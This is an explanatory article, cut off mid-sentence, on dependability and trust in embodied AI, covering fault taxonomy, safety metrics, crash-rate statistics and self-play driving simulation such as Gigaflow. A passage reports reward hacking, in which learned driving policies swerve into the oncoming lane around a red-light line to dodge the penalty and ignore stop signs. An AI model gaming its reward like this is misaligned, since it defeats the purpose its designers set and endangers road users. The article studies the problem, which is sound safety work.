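# Dependable and trustworthy autonomy in AI systems that act in the physical world

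## What dependability and trustworthiness mean for a machine that learns

An embodied AI system is a machine with sensors and actuators whose behaviour comes at least partly from machine learning. Examples include robotaxis, drones, warehouse arms and household robots. Engineers train a policy, the rule that turns what the machine senses into what it does, from recorded examples or by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. The machine then works among people, vehicles and other robots that it did not encounter in training, and its mistakes can seriously injure people.

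The question of when people should rely on a machine is much older than machine learning. Computer engineers set up a joint committee in 1980 to agree on terms for dependable systems. Meanwhile, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, observed pilots and plant operators relying on automation too much or too little. Most of the vocabulary from both fields also applies to learned behaviour, but some of the methods do not, mainly because they start from a complete written specification of what the machine should do.

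### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), a standard reference for the engineering terms, defines dependability in two ways. The original definition is the ability to deliver service "that can justifiably be trusted". The alternative can be used as a test of whether a system is dependable, and requires that the system avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. It allows some failures because every real system fails occasionally, and no system would count as dependable otherwise. The taxonomy leaves the acceptable level to be chosen for each application.

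Dependability has five attributes. Picture a wheeled robot with one arm that carries hot drinks to the residents of a care home.

- Availability is readiness for correct service: the robot has charge and works at breakfast time.
- Reliability is continuity of correct service: it finishes the round.
- Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings: it scalds nobody.
- Integrity is the absence of improper alterations: no intruder or broken download has changed its software.
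- Maintainability is the ability to undergo repair and modification.

These attributes can conflict. A robot that never leaves its charger is very safe but does no useful work, and Avizienis and colleagues list availability and safety among the pairs that designers must trade off. They also treat every attribute as probabilistic, because faults are unavoidable.

The taxonomy gives separate meanings to three words that everyday speech mixes up. A failure is an event in which the service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. Suppose the developers of the care-home robot trained its vision model on thousands of corridor pictures, almost none of which contained a walking frame. That gap is a fault, and it can lie dormant for months. Then a resident leaves a frame in the corridor, the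 vision model misses it, and the robot's map marks that patch of floor as free. The fault is now active, and the wrong map entry is an error. If the robot turns away before it reaches the frame, the error causes no failure, as is the case with many errors. If the robot hits the frame, the service has failed. The chain may then continue in another system, for example when a second robot coming the other way meets the fallen frame, which its designers never planned for.

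The distinction between a fault and a failure matters most after an accident. A collision report describes the failure, but a lasting repair has to correct the underlying fault, which may be hard to find. Avizienis and colleagues call most of the faults that remain in large software after development "elusive" because they become active only under rare combinations of internal state and outside events, which testers struggle to reproduce.

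A system fails when it does not serve its intended purpose, and the written specification is only an attempt to describe that purpose. If a robot keeps the 30 centimetres from people that its specification requires, but swings a steaming cup past the face of someone in a wheelchair, the fault is in the specification. People may not notice such a fault until it has caused harm.

Engineers deal with faults in four ways. Prevention keeps faults out of the system, for instance by collecting pictures of walking aids before training starts. Tolerance keeps the faults that do get in from causing failures, as when a touch-sensitive bumper halts the wheels regardless of what the map contains. Removal finds and repairs faults, in testing or after release. Forecasting estimates how many faults remain, how often they will become active and how bad the results will be. Prevention and tolerance give the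 system its ability to deliver good service, while removal and forecasting give people grounds for confidence in that ability. For learned systems, justifying this confidence has proved harder than providing the ability.

Duplicating a learned component does not protect against faults in its design. Duplicated hardware helps because two circuits rarely burn out at the same moment, but a design fault is present in both copies. Two cameras feeding two copies of the same vision model will both miss the walking frame. Protection against that kind of fault requires a second channel of separate design, such as the bumper. Runtime assurance applies the same principle by having a monitor hand control from a learned policy to a simpler, checked controller when a limit is about to be broken.

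### Trust as an attitude, trustworthiness as a property

People can have far more or far less confidence in a machine than its dependability justifies. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow from that attitude. Trustworthiness is the machine's property of deserving trust, based on evidence that others can examine.

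Lee and See use "calibration" to mean the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Overtrust leads to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. Lee and See advise designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust.

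Good everyday performance can make people's trust in a machine less well calibrated. They watch a highly trusted machine less, so their trust may keep growing despite occasional faults. In experiments that Lee and See review, people doing several tasks at once missed failures of highly reliable automation, whereas people who only monitored it caught almost all of them. Repeat experiments with experienced pilots and infrequent faults showed the same pattern. A human supervisor is therefore least likely to catch the rare failures of a reliable system, which are the failures a developer would most like a supervisor to catch.

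Lee and See also distinguish trustworthy automation from what they call trustable automation, which people understand well enough to know when to rely on it. The most capable algorithm may be so complex that nobody can tell when it is in a situation it can't handle, so they suggest that a simpler, less capable one may sometimes be better. Large neural networks present this problem because they are capable but hard to understand.

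Their review is mostly about operators, who can switch the automation off. Avizienis and colleagues define trust as "accepted dependence" and note that people may accept it without thinking, or unwillingly because they have no alternative. Many people around an embodied AI system are in this position. A resident who meets the drinks robot in a corridor, or a cyclist next to a robotaxi, depends on the machine without having formed a view of it. Better displays and training cannot calibrate these people's reliance, so the evidence has to satisfy someone who acts on their behalf.

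### Sustained safe success

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a July 2026 survey by Yang, Chen and colleagues, addresses what that evidence should establish. It defines trustworthy embodied intelligence as "sustained safe success", meaning that the system reliably completes its intended tasks, even as it and its surroundings vary, while risk stays within acceptable bounds. Capability and safety are both necessary, and neither makes up for a lack of the other.

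To measure this, they propose a safe-success rate, the fraction of trials in which the robot completes the task without an unacceptable violation. Each trial has one of four outcomes: safe success, safe failure, unsafe success or unsafe failure. An ordinary completion rate doesn't distinguish unsafe success from safe success. If the drinks robot delivers the tea after forcing a resident against the wall, the trial still counts as a success.

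The new rate alone does not solve the problem. Suppose two robots each run 100 trials. The first has 84 safe successes, 6 unsafe successes, 8 safe failures and 2 unsafe failures, and the second has 84 safe successes and 16 safe failures. Both score 84%, but the first behaved unsafely in eight trials and the second in none. The survey therefore recommends that evaluators report the four outcomes alongside the rate. It also recommends reporting the severity of violations, because otherwise a hard blow counts the same as a brief activation of a safety filter.

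The most useful claim in Yang and colleagues' paper is that trustworthiness is a property of the whole deployed system, and that no model, component or benchmark score can have it alone. Accurate perception does not guarantee a safe plan, and a stable controller may faithfully carry out an unsafe instruction. Parts that engineers have verified individually may still fail together because their assumptions conflict. If the drinks robot carries a heavier tray, its braking distance grows, so the old safety results no longer apply even though the neural network's weights are unchanged.

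The claim "this model is safe" is therefore incomplete. A complete claim specifies the configuration, the tasks, the machine's body and surroundings, who has authority over the machine, and the evidence. The survey presents no experiments to support this view, but the engineering argument is hard to fault. Claims with so many conditions are, however, difficult for buyers and regulators to compare, and a developer can always make a claim true by narrowing its scope. The survey addresses these problems with a scale from T0 to T5 that grades how strong a claim the evidence supports.

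Two tools from existing practice help structure such claims. An operational design domain states the conditions (places, speeds, weather, times) in which a system is meant to work. The idea comes from automated driving, and for robots it must also cover tools, payloads, kinds of object and closeness to people. Yang and colleagues reject "indoor operation" as too broad to mean much. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the drinks robot, the top claim might be that it can carry lidded cups along the ground-floor corridors by day, with staff on call, at an accepted level of risk. Narrower claims about detecting people, limiting force and handling breakdowns support the top claim. Each comes with its evidence and assumptions, so a reader who doubts the top claim can look for an assumption that does not hold.

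### What changes when behaviour is learned

Conventional assurance checks a system against a specification, but a learned policy often has no complete specification. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026), a report on discussions at a programme of the AAAI conference, describes a gap between two levels of description. A goal such as "do not harm humans" is too ambiguous to turn into a formal requirement, while pixels and neural activations are precise but nobody can write a meaningful safety rule about them. A rule between these levels might require the robot's arm to stay at least 20 centimetres from any person. Proving that the robot follows this rule requires knowing every person's position, which comes from a learned vision model whose own reliability is in doubt.

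Official approval is difficult for the same reason. In *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems*, a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, Rueß (2022) observed that certification regimes require engineers to specify and verify a system's behaviour and operating context before it enters service. Engineers cannot do this for either the behaviour or the operating context of a self-learning machine in open surroundings.

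Learned behaviour also depends on the situations that training included. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which a policy trained or passed its tests and those it now meets. Rueß expects, but has not tested, that a driving controller that works well on the outskirts of Phoenix, where it trained, would fail miserably in the streets of Algiers. The reasoning is that the controller has fitted its outputs to a particular set of driving scenes, and good performance there gives no reason to expect good performance in radically different ones. Smaller shifts are more common and harder to spot, such as when the care home lays a shiny new floor, a lens slowly gets dirty, or the residents grow used to the robot and stop making way for it.

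The effects of an update are harder to trace in a neural network than in ordinary code. When a programmer changes ten lines of code, other engineers can often trace which functions those lines affect. Retraining a network on pictures of walking frames adjusts parameters it also uses to detect cats, doorways and people on the floor. Yang and colleagues therefore ask for an impact analysis after every safety-relevant change, with targeted tests for minor changes and a renewed evaluation for those that affect core behaviour. They warn against releasing an update merely because it improves an average score. Updates also complicate maintainability, one of the five attributes of dependability, because even an update that repairs a known fault makes the evidence gathered on the previous version less applicable to the new one. In a machine that learns continuously in service, this would happen all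 the time. Zheng and colleagues conclude that reliability is a process that continues throughout a system's life and that no single certificate can establish it.

### Why stopping is not always safe

An emergency stop is the simplest protection for many machines. The 2004 taxonomy distinguishes fail-stop systems, whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, only halts, from fail-safe systems, whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, only minor. A robot arm bolted to the floor inside a cage can be both, because it hurts nobody when it stops moving.

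Stopping is not always safe for a robot that works outside a cage. A two-legged robot that cuts its motors falls over. The drinks robot may freeze while holding a hot cup above someone's lap, while a resident is leaning on it, or in a doorway that people need during a fire. Yang and colleagues conclude that no response is safe everywhere, and that the right one may be to retreat, put down the load, hold still with reduced force or pass control to a person. Engineers call the state that such a manoeuvre aims for the minimum-risk condition, and it depends on the robot's task and body.

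This makes fallback much more demanding than a cut-off switch. A controlled retreat requires power, working brakes and some knowledge of the surroundings when part of the system has already failed, so the fallback needs its own evidence that it works. People can help when there is time to think, but they react too slowly to handle many losses of balance and collisions. An emergency button is of little use to someone who lacks the information or time to use it.

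### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the drinks robot completes 300 rounds without hurting anyone. How dangerous might it still be? Let *p* be the chance of an injury on one round, and assume that the rounds are independent and *p* stays the same. The chance of *n* rounds in a row without injury is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a record this clean would turn up only 5% of the time:

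(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean rounds, the bound is 1%. In a home with ten rounds a day, that would allow an injury every ten days on average. The record is not evidence that the robot is that bad, but it is too short to rule that out.

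Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, brought this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The difficulty in driving is that the benchmark is so good. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, puts the death rate for 2025 at 1.10 per 100 million vehicle-miles, down from 1.19 in 2024. Treat each mile as a trial. A fleet would have to drive 3 ÷ 0.000000011 miles, or about 272 million with the unrounded constant, without one death before its developer could claim with 95% confidence that it is no deadlier than current traffic. Stronger claims, and records with a death in them, need more:

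| Claim at 95% confidence | Deaths in the record | Miles needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No more than 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles | 0 | 272 million |
| No more than 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles | 1 | 431 million |
| No more than half that rate | 0 | 545 million |
| No more than half that rate | 1 | 863 million |

Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. The fleet would cover about 22 million miles a year and need more than twelve years to drive the distance required in the first row of the table. The required distance depends slightly on the benchmark. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) projects 0.99 deaths per 100 million miles for the first quarter of 2026, which raises the required distance to 303 million miles. *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, from the non-profit National Safety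 Council, estimates 1.12, which lowers it to 267 million.

A good system can also fail this test. A fleet twice as safe as current traffic would still average one and a half deaths in 272 million miles. Its chance of having none, as the first row of the table requires, is about 22%, so it would fail more than three times in four.

The formula's assumptions cause more trouble than its arithmetic. It applies only if all the miles come from one unchanging system, driven under the conditions of its future use. A fleet that gets new software every few weeks has no such record, unless its developer can argue that the old miles still count for the new version. The national rate also covers all kinds of roads, weather and drivers, including drunk ones, whereas a robotaxi service may keep to mild weather and city speeds. A fair comparison needs human figures for similar roads. Injuries and minor crashes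 are far more common than deaths, so counting them yields usable numbers much sooner, but using minor crashes to draw conclusions about fatal ones requires justification.

No developer can collect hundreds of millions of road miles for each version before releasing it. Developers can accumulate miles more easily in simulation, and they need fewer of them if they use methods such as importance sampling, which produces dangerous situations more often than they would occur by chance and then corrects the results for the difference. The value of simulated miles depends on what the simulation allows the machine and everyone around it to do.

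### Replay, closed-loop and multi-agent simulation

In replay, testers feed a recording from real sensors to the policy and compare its outputs with what happened. Replay is cheap and uses real images. It works well for finding things a vision model misses, such as walking frames, or things that last week's version detected and this week's does not. It cannot show what the policy's own choices would have led to, because the recording does not change in response to them. For example, a resident may have stepped into the corridor in front of the robot and crossed safely because the old policy slowed down. If a new policy does not slow down, the replay will still show the resident crossing at the recorded pace, and testers may never notice that the two would have collided. Replay can also produce false alarms. If a policy brakes sooner than the original driver did, a recorded car behind it cannot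 respond and may appear to hit it.

Closed-loop simulation lets the tested system's actions change what happens next. When the robot turns its wheel, its simulated position changes, and the next camera image comes from the new position. Small errors can add up, and testers can watch whether the policy recovers or drifts further into situations it never trained on. But everything the robot senses comes from a model, so it may behave differently in simulation than in the world. This difference is called the sim-to-real gap. Yang and colleagues list friction, force, deformable objects, actuator limits and communication delay among the things a learned simulator may leave out, and they caution that realistic images do not establish that contact or risk will carry over. In their table of test methods, they rate simulation as covering the policy's behaviour and the closed loop well, timing and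 physical contact only in part, and field exposure not at all.

A closed-loop simulation can still contain people who walk along fixed paths whatever the machine does. Multi-agent simulation makes the other drivers, pilots, people or robots act and react as well. Testers need this to see two robots block each other in a doorway, a merging car and its neighbour each wait for the other, or one hard stop spread down a line of traffic. The weak point is then the models of these other agents. If the simulated residents always step aside, a policy that pushes through will score well, even though some real residents cannot step aside.

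Running more simulations does not solve this problem. If a robot makes a million simulated corridor trips without a collision, the 95% upper bound on its collision rate is three per million trips, but that bound applies only to simulated corridors with simulated residents. Another million trips would not show how far those residents differ from real ones. Only comparison with physical results can measure that difference. Training and testing in the same simulator makes the problem worse. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward in the simulator, including behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong, and the test then counts that behaviour as a success.

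## A driving policy trained only against simulated copies of itself

Engineers who simulate traffic can write rules for the other drivers by hand or fit them to recordings of people. Self-play requires neither, because the other agents are copies or variants of the learner. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple (2025) used self-play at a scale they describe as orders of magnitude beyond earlier driving experiments. Agents in their simulator, Gigaflow, drove 1.6 billion km, and the resulting policy beat the best earlier systems on three driving benchmarks without training on any human driving. How strongly these results support claims of dependability depends on how the simulated world worked.

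### The simulated world

Gigaflow runs 38,400 worlds in parallel on eight graphics processors (GPUs), with up to 150 agents in each. It stretches, shears and flips eight synthetic road maps, which have 136 km of lanes in total, into 128 variants. Agents start at random places and drive to random destinations, often through intermediate waypoints. The scenes are unscripted, and traffic jams, zipper merges and gridlock arise because many agents need the same piece of road.

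One neural network drives every agent. The simulator varies the agents' dimensions, from a box 0.8 m square, about the footprint of a pedestrian, to a vehicle 7 m long. It also varies their top speed and their response to throttle and steering.

Each agent receives its own speed, size and position in the lane, the nearby lanes and road edges, and the state of nearby traffic lights. It also receives the position, heading, speed and size of the 20 nearest road users within 200 m, but not their destinations or driving styles. Every 0.3 seconds it picks one of 12 actions, each combining changes in forward and sideways acceleration.

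The team also deliberately made some of the drivers unreliable. Up to 5% of agents occasionally do not see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply at arbitrary moments. The network doesn't learn from these agents' own trajectories, but the agents around them have to cope with their behavior.

### How the reward produces cautious and aggressive drivers

The main terms of the reward are these, with a weight α that the simulator draws at random for each agent and each term at the start of an episode:

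| Event | Reward | Range of α |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reaching a waypoint or destination | +1 | none |
| Collision | −(α + 0.1 × speed in m/s) | 0 to 3 |
| Leaving the road | −α | 0 to 3 |
| Crossing a stop line at a red light | −α | 0 to 1 |
| Harsh acceleration or jerk, per step and limit exceeded | −α | 0 to 0.1 |

Smaller terms favour keeping to the lane, facing the right way and moving forward, and discourage reversing and wasting time.

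In a collision at 10 m/s (36 km/h), an agent with a collision weight of 0 loses 1 point, the same amount it earns at a single waypoint, while an agent with a weight of 3 loses 4 points. The first agent will therefore push into gaps that the second avoids. An agent whose red-light weight is close to zero has little reason to stop at red, and a very small number of agents will drive against traffic.

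Each agent receives its own weights as an input, so a single network learns the whole range of driving styles, and engineers can later select a cautious one by setting the weights. Because no agent receives the others' weights, each has to drive in a way that works next to neighbours whose styles it doesn't know.

Some details of the simulated world compensate for quirks of reinforcement learning. Training discounts later rewards, so even a law-abiding agent would benefit from running a red light if the wait were long enough. The team capped red lights at ten seconds during training, and the policy still waited at the longer ones in the benchmarks.

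### The decision problem with many learners

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues model this world as a partially observed stochastic game. At each step the world is in a state *s*, which includes every road user's position, speed and destination and the state of every light. Agent *i* receives only an observation *oᵢ* of that state, together with its own weights *cᵢ*. It draws an action *aᵢ* from the policy π(*aᵢ* | *oᵢ*, *cᵢ*). All the agents act at once, and their joint action determines the probabilities of the next state:

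*P*(*s′* | *s*, *a₁*, …, *aₙ*).

Each agent then receives its own reward *rᵢ*, and training tries to maximise each agent's expected discounted total,

*Jᵢ* = E[Σₜ γᵗ *rᵢ*(*t*)], with γ = 0.999.

At 0.3 seconds a step, a reward loses half its weight when it lies about three and a half minutes ahead.

With a single learner, the rules of the world stay fixed while it learns. Here the other drivers are part of the world that each learner faces. From agent *i*'s position, the chance of reaching state *s′* after action *aᵢ* is

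*Pᵢ*(*s′* | *s*, *aᵢ*) = Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a₁*, …, *aₙ*) × Π π(*aⱼ* | *oⱼ*, *cⱼ*),

where the sum runs over everything the others might do and the product runs over every other agent *j*. The policy π appears on the right-hand side. Each training update changes π, which changes *Pᵢ*, so the problem shifts while the agent is solving it. This is what researchers mean when they call the environment non-stationary.

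When a policy trains against copies of itself, its habits for merging and yielding develop together. Suppose that going is worth 1 to a merging car if the car behind yields and −4 if it does not, while waiting for a larger gap is worth 0.3. If the car behind yields with probability *p*, going is worth *p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 4 on average. This is 0.5 at *p* = 0.9, so the agent should go, but 0 at *p* = 0.8, so it should wait. Early in training, the other cars move almost at random, and waiting is the better choice. As they get better at yielding, going becomes the better choice, and once merging cars routinely go, yielding becomes even more worthwhile.

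### The training algorithm and its cost

The team trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. The agents drive for 128 steps with the current policy. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward each situation should lead to. The advantage *A* of an action is the amount by which things went better or worse than that estimate. PPO then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, in small steps. If ρ is an action's new probability divided by its old one, the method maximises the average of

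min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × *A*),

so it gains nothing by moving a probability more than 20% in the favoured direction in one round.

Most driving is uneventful and the critic predicts its outcome well, so the network learns almost nothing from it. Gigaflow discards every step whose advantage is smaller than 1% of a running average of the largest advantages. This removes about 80% of the data and more than doubles the training speed. In a shorter comparison, training without the filter also levelled off at a clearly worse result on one set of benchmark routes.

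A full run covers a trillion steps, equal to 9,500 years of driving, and takes under ten days on one machine with eight GPUs. At the reported price of about $5 per million km, the whole run costs around $8,000. The policy mastered many of its harder skills, such as merging three streams of traffic around a road closure, only between 90 million and 1.6 billion km into training.

### Results among copies and on three benchmarks

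For the endurance test, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues put 50 agents in each world, set all of them to a cautious style, removed the random disturbances to vehicle motion and let the policy decide 15 times a second. The agents averaged 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents. For reference, they cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for US drivers, and one crash of any kind per 24,800 km for human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. The comparison favors the policy because the human drivers shared the road with all sorts of drivers, while each simulated car met only cautious copies of itself.

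The benchmarks are a harder test, since other people built them and filled them with different traffic. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report these scores out of 100:

| Benchmark | Scenes | Other vehicles | Gigaflow | Best earlier system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CARLA | Routes of 1–3 km with staged hazards | Rule-based | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan | 1,118 short scenes from recorded driving | A car-following formula, along lane centres | 93.8 | 92.2 |
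| Waymax | 44,097 recorded scenes of 8 seconds | A car-following formula, along recorded paths | 99.16 | 94.3 at most |

The same policy produced all three results without adjustment, although it was compared with specialist policies. However, Gigaflow's training maps are distorted versions of CARLA's, so CARLA's roads were not entirely new to the policy. Waymax has no overall score, so the team devised one and assumed that the rival policies had made full progress.

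No person reacted to anything the policy did in these tests, so the abstract's phrase "amidst human drivers" is a generous description. Recordings of human drivers supplied the starting positions in nuPlan and Waymax, and also the paths in Waymax, but a formula controlled when the other cars sped up or braked.

The policy had 187 collisions in Waymax. The team watched all of them and judged that only five were avoidable and the policy's fault. Most of the rest came from other cars swerving into it or from scenes that began with two road users already overlapping. The 44,097 scenes add up to 98 hours of driving, so even counting only those five, the policy caused a collision about every 20 hours. It went 17.5 years between collisions when driving among copies of itself. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because recorded scenes contain perception errors and may be busier than ordinary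 driving, and five collisions are too few to give a precise rate. But the rates differ by a factor of several thousand, and this gap appeared when the policy moved from one simulator to another.

### A smaller study with recorded starting positions

Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, wanted dependable simulated traffic for testing other systems. They used the simulator from *GPUDrive* (2024), which runs at over a million steps per second. Each agent started from a real position in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of nine-second traffic recordings, and had to reach the place where the recorded road user ended up. The reward had three terms: 1 for reaching the goal, −0.75 for a collision and −0.75 for leaving the road.

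After a day of training on one GPU, the agents reached 99.81% of their goals in 10,000 scenes they had not trained on, with a collision rate of 0.44% and an off-road rate of 0.31%. These averages include agents that start right next to their goals. Excluding those agents, the figures are 99.4%, 0.5% and 0.6%. A 0.5% chance of collision in nine seconds is equivalent to one collision per half hour of driving, which the researchers acknowledge is well below human ability. Around 9% of the scenes contained at least one failure.

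Failures clustered in roundabouts, tight corners, crowded junctions and other places where layouts are rare or agents have to take turns. The researchers also altered 13 scenes so that the goals lay behind the cars, which almost never happens in the recordings, and success fell from 100% to 53.5%. Fifteen minutes of further training brought it back to 100%, but the agents were tested on the same 13 scenes they had just practised, so this only shows that fine-tuning can quickly fix a weakness somebody has already found.

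### What the policy receives as input

Gigaflow's policy gets a list of nearby objects with their sizes, positions and speeds. A real car has to infer this list from cameras and other sensors, and can get it wrong. The simulator adds some noise and leaves out distant objects but doesn't model how one vehicle hides another. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues write that their work "has been conducted entirely in simulation" and largely omits perception. The nuPlan and Waymax scores are somewhat reassuring because those scenes derive from real sensor data, with missing lights and late-appearing obstacles, but they don't test the policy together with the perception system of a moving car.

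Later projects have started to close this part of the sim-to-real gap. *Pictura* (2026) points out that hardly any on-board sensor could supply the kind of input Gigaflow uses, and trains instead with a camera-like view that shows the shapes of boxes, lanes and lines but not their real appearance. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) also trains directly from pixels.

Differences in vehicle physics cause similar trouble. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, followed Gigaflow's approach on a map of Tartu in Estonia, where they hope to put a policy on a real car. When first moved to the CARLA simulator, their policies steered too much or too little and made no meaningful progress. The researchers fixed this by varying each training vehicle's steering and acceleration response by up to 10%, without giving the policy the variation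 as input. Because changing simulators can stop a policy from working, moving it to a real car requires separate evidence that it will work there.

### Conventions that only copies share

In chess, one player's gain is the other's loss, and self-play with a simple reward for winning is enough to produce strong play against any opponent. Driving mixes competition with cooperation. Two cars that meet at a narrow gap both do well as long as they agree on which goes first. Many conventions for deciding this work equally well, and self-play may settle on one that people don't use.

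In the merge above, a policy trained among copies that yield nine times in ten learns to go. Among people who yield eight times in ten, the same policy collides in one merge in five instead of one in ten. Testing it among copies will never reveal this, because the copies still yield nine times in ten.

Gigaflow's reward specifies some driving conventions in advance, such as the direction of travel in a lane, but not others, including how much room to leave and how fast to pull out. In Waymax, the policy's path was on average 5.9 m from the recorded human's, compared with 2.3 m for a system trained by imitation. A path that differs from the human's can be safe, but people nearby still have to predict where the car will go.

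Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured the problem more directly. They trained one policy by plain self-play, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. It collided in 1.0% of test scenes when copies drove the other cars and in 2.7% when the other cars replayed human recordings. Some of the replayed cars drove into the policy's car, but the policy was still at fault in 2.1% of scenes. It drove fast, squeezed through narrow gaps and finished its trips in 38 steps on average, compared with 64 for a version trained with some human data. This result doesn't transfer directly to Gigaflow, which uses a richer reward and random driving styles partly to prevent such habits.

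### What counts as an incident

The figure of 3 million km counts only collisions and departures from the road. It would not change if the car ran a red light, forced a cyclist to brake or blocked a junction for an hour. It therefore measures how often the policy violates a very short specification, which omits much of what people need from a car.

The benchmarks also differ on that specification. CARLA penalizes running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting a car, while nuPlan doesn't penalize it at all. Fault is just as hard to define. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attributed all 15 of their policy's nuPlan collisions to bad data or other road users, yet nuPlan's automatic rule gave the policy 98.4 rather than 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions.

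A policy can also satisfy the reward while defeating its purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. In the simulator that Sisask and colleagues used, a red light is a coloured line across the lane that enters a junction. Some cars avoided the penalty by swinging into the oncoming lane and driving around the end of the line. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the team inspected. Most of the others arose because CARLA has a different rule for cars that are already past the line when the light changes. The policies also often ignored stop signs, because the reward didn't require them to stop. This created danger in 14% of the 117 cases the team watched.

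Their driving score on the standard CARLA routes was about 30, against Gigaflow's 93. Their networks were ten times smaller, had at most 630 years of experience and never trained on CARLA's maps, so this isn't strictly a failed replication. They were puzzled that Gigaflow hardly ever ran a red light, since its traffic-light rules were very similar to theirs. Gigaflow's good behaviour evidently depends on details that another team could not easily recover from the paper.

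Simulator bugs also matter when incidents become this rare. The Gigaflow team found that coding errors came to dominate the recorded collisions, and repeatedly watched videos to find and remove them. Most of the last off-road events came from gaps between lanes in the map files, some under a millimetre wide. Reviewing recorded incidents can catch bugs that produce false ones, but not bugs that prevent a real collision from being recorded.

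### Varied partners and a little human data

One way to address the problem of conventions is to make the copies less alike. Gigaflow does this by giving agents random weights and bodies and by making some drivers erratic. Its success among the cars in CARLA and nuPlan is good evidence that the policy doesn't depend on encountering copies of itself. But every agent, including pedestrians, follows the same simplified model of a steered vehicle, so a simulated pedestrian can't step sideways. *SHRED* (2026) gives vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists separate physics, rewards and ways of choosing destinations, though its agents still vary only in ways that a designer thought to include.

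The other reply brings human driving back in as a restraint. *SPACeR* (2025) holds self-play close to a large model of human driving. In their 2026 study, Cornelisse and colleagues asked how little human data would do. They trained a small network, the anchor τ, to imitate as little as ten minutes of recorded driving, froze it, and then ran self-play with an added penalty:

*L* = *L*(PPO) + λ E[*D*(τ(· | *o*) ‖ π(· | *o*))].

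Training minimizes *L*, λ sets the strength of the restraint, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The penalty grows steeply when the policy gives almost no probability to an action that is likely under the anchor. The policy can still improve on the anchor, but abandoning human habits increases *L*.

At-fault collisions with replayed humans fell from 2.1% of scenes to 0.7% with 30 minutes of data and to 0.6% with three hours. An imitation system with 52 days of data had such collisions in 1.6% of scenes. Collisions with an impact above 15 mph, where serious injury becomes much more likely, fell from about 50 per 10,000 scenes to one. However, the policy trained with 30 minutes of data left the road in 1.4% of scenes, up from 0.6%.

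Training directly against the recordings doesn't work as well, because the policies adapt to partners that never respond. Policies trained this way had at-fault collisions in only 0.2–0.3% of scenes against the recordings, but did worse than the anchored policies when tested with copies of themselves.

*TerraZero* (2026), another driving project without human demonstrations, argues that an earlier anchored method limits what self-play can discover because it ties behaviour to what the recorded drivers happened to do. The recordings also contain few examples of the situations that matter most. On the 200 hardest interactive scenes, the at-fault rate of the anchored policies rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%.

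Eugene Vinitsky, who co-authored the Gigaflow paper and both studies by Cornelisse and colleagues, has worked on self-play with and without human data. The 2026 study does not establish whether its results would carry over to real roads, since its simulated humans either replay a recording or follow a formula. A volunteer at a driving simulator would provide real human reactions to the policy, but only one hour of interaction per hour, while Gigaflow generates 42 years of driving in that time.

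## Testing for rare crashes with adversarial simulated traffic

Gigaflow's collision rate comes from a simulation in which engineers chose how careless the drivers would be. To estimate how often a car would crash on real roads, testers need simulated drivers who make dangerous moves about as often as real ones do. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) puts the average for US drivers at about 1.9 crashes per million miles, so a faithful simulator would spend nearly all its time on trips without a crash. The study combined importance sampling with reinforcement learning to make simulated crashes thousands of times more common.

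### Importance sampling

Suppose a car crashes on one ordinary trip in a million. Testers who simulate *n* ordinary trips can estimate the crash rate *p* from the fraction that end in a crash. At 95% confidence, the margin of error, as a fraction of *p*, is about

1.96 × √((1 − *p*) / (*np*)).

Estimating a crash probability *p* to within 10% takes about *n* = 384(1 − *p*)/*p* trips, which is 384 million when *p* is one in a million. Nearly all the information would come from the roughly 384 crashes in those trips.

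Importance sampling is a way to get the crashes sooner. Let *x* stand for everything the other vehicles do on a trip, *P*(*x*) for its probability in ordinary traffic and *q*(*x*) for its probability in the test traffic. Testers draw *n* trips from *q* and calculate

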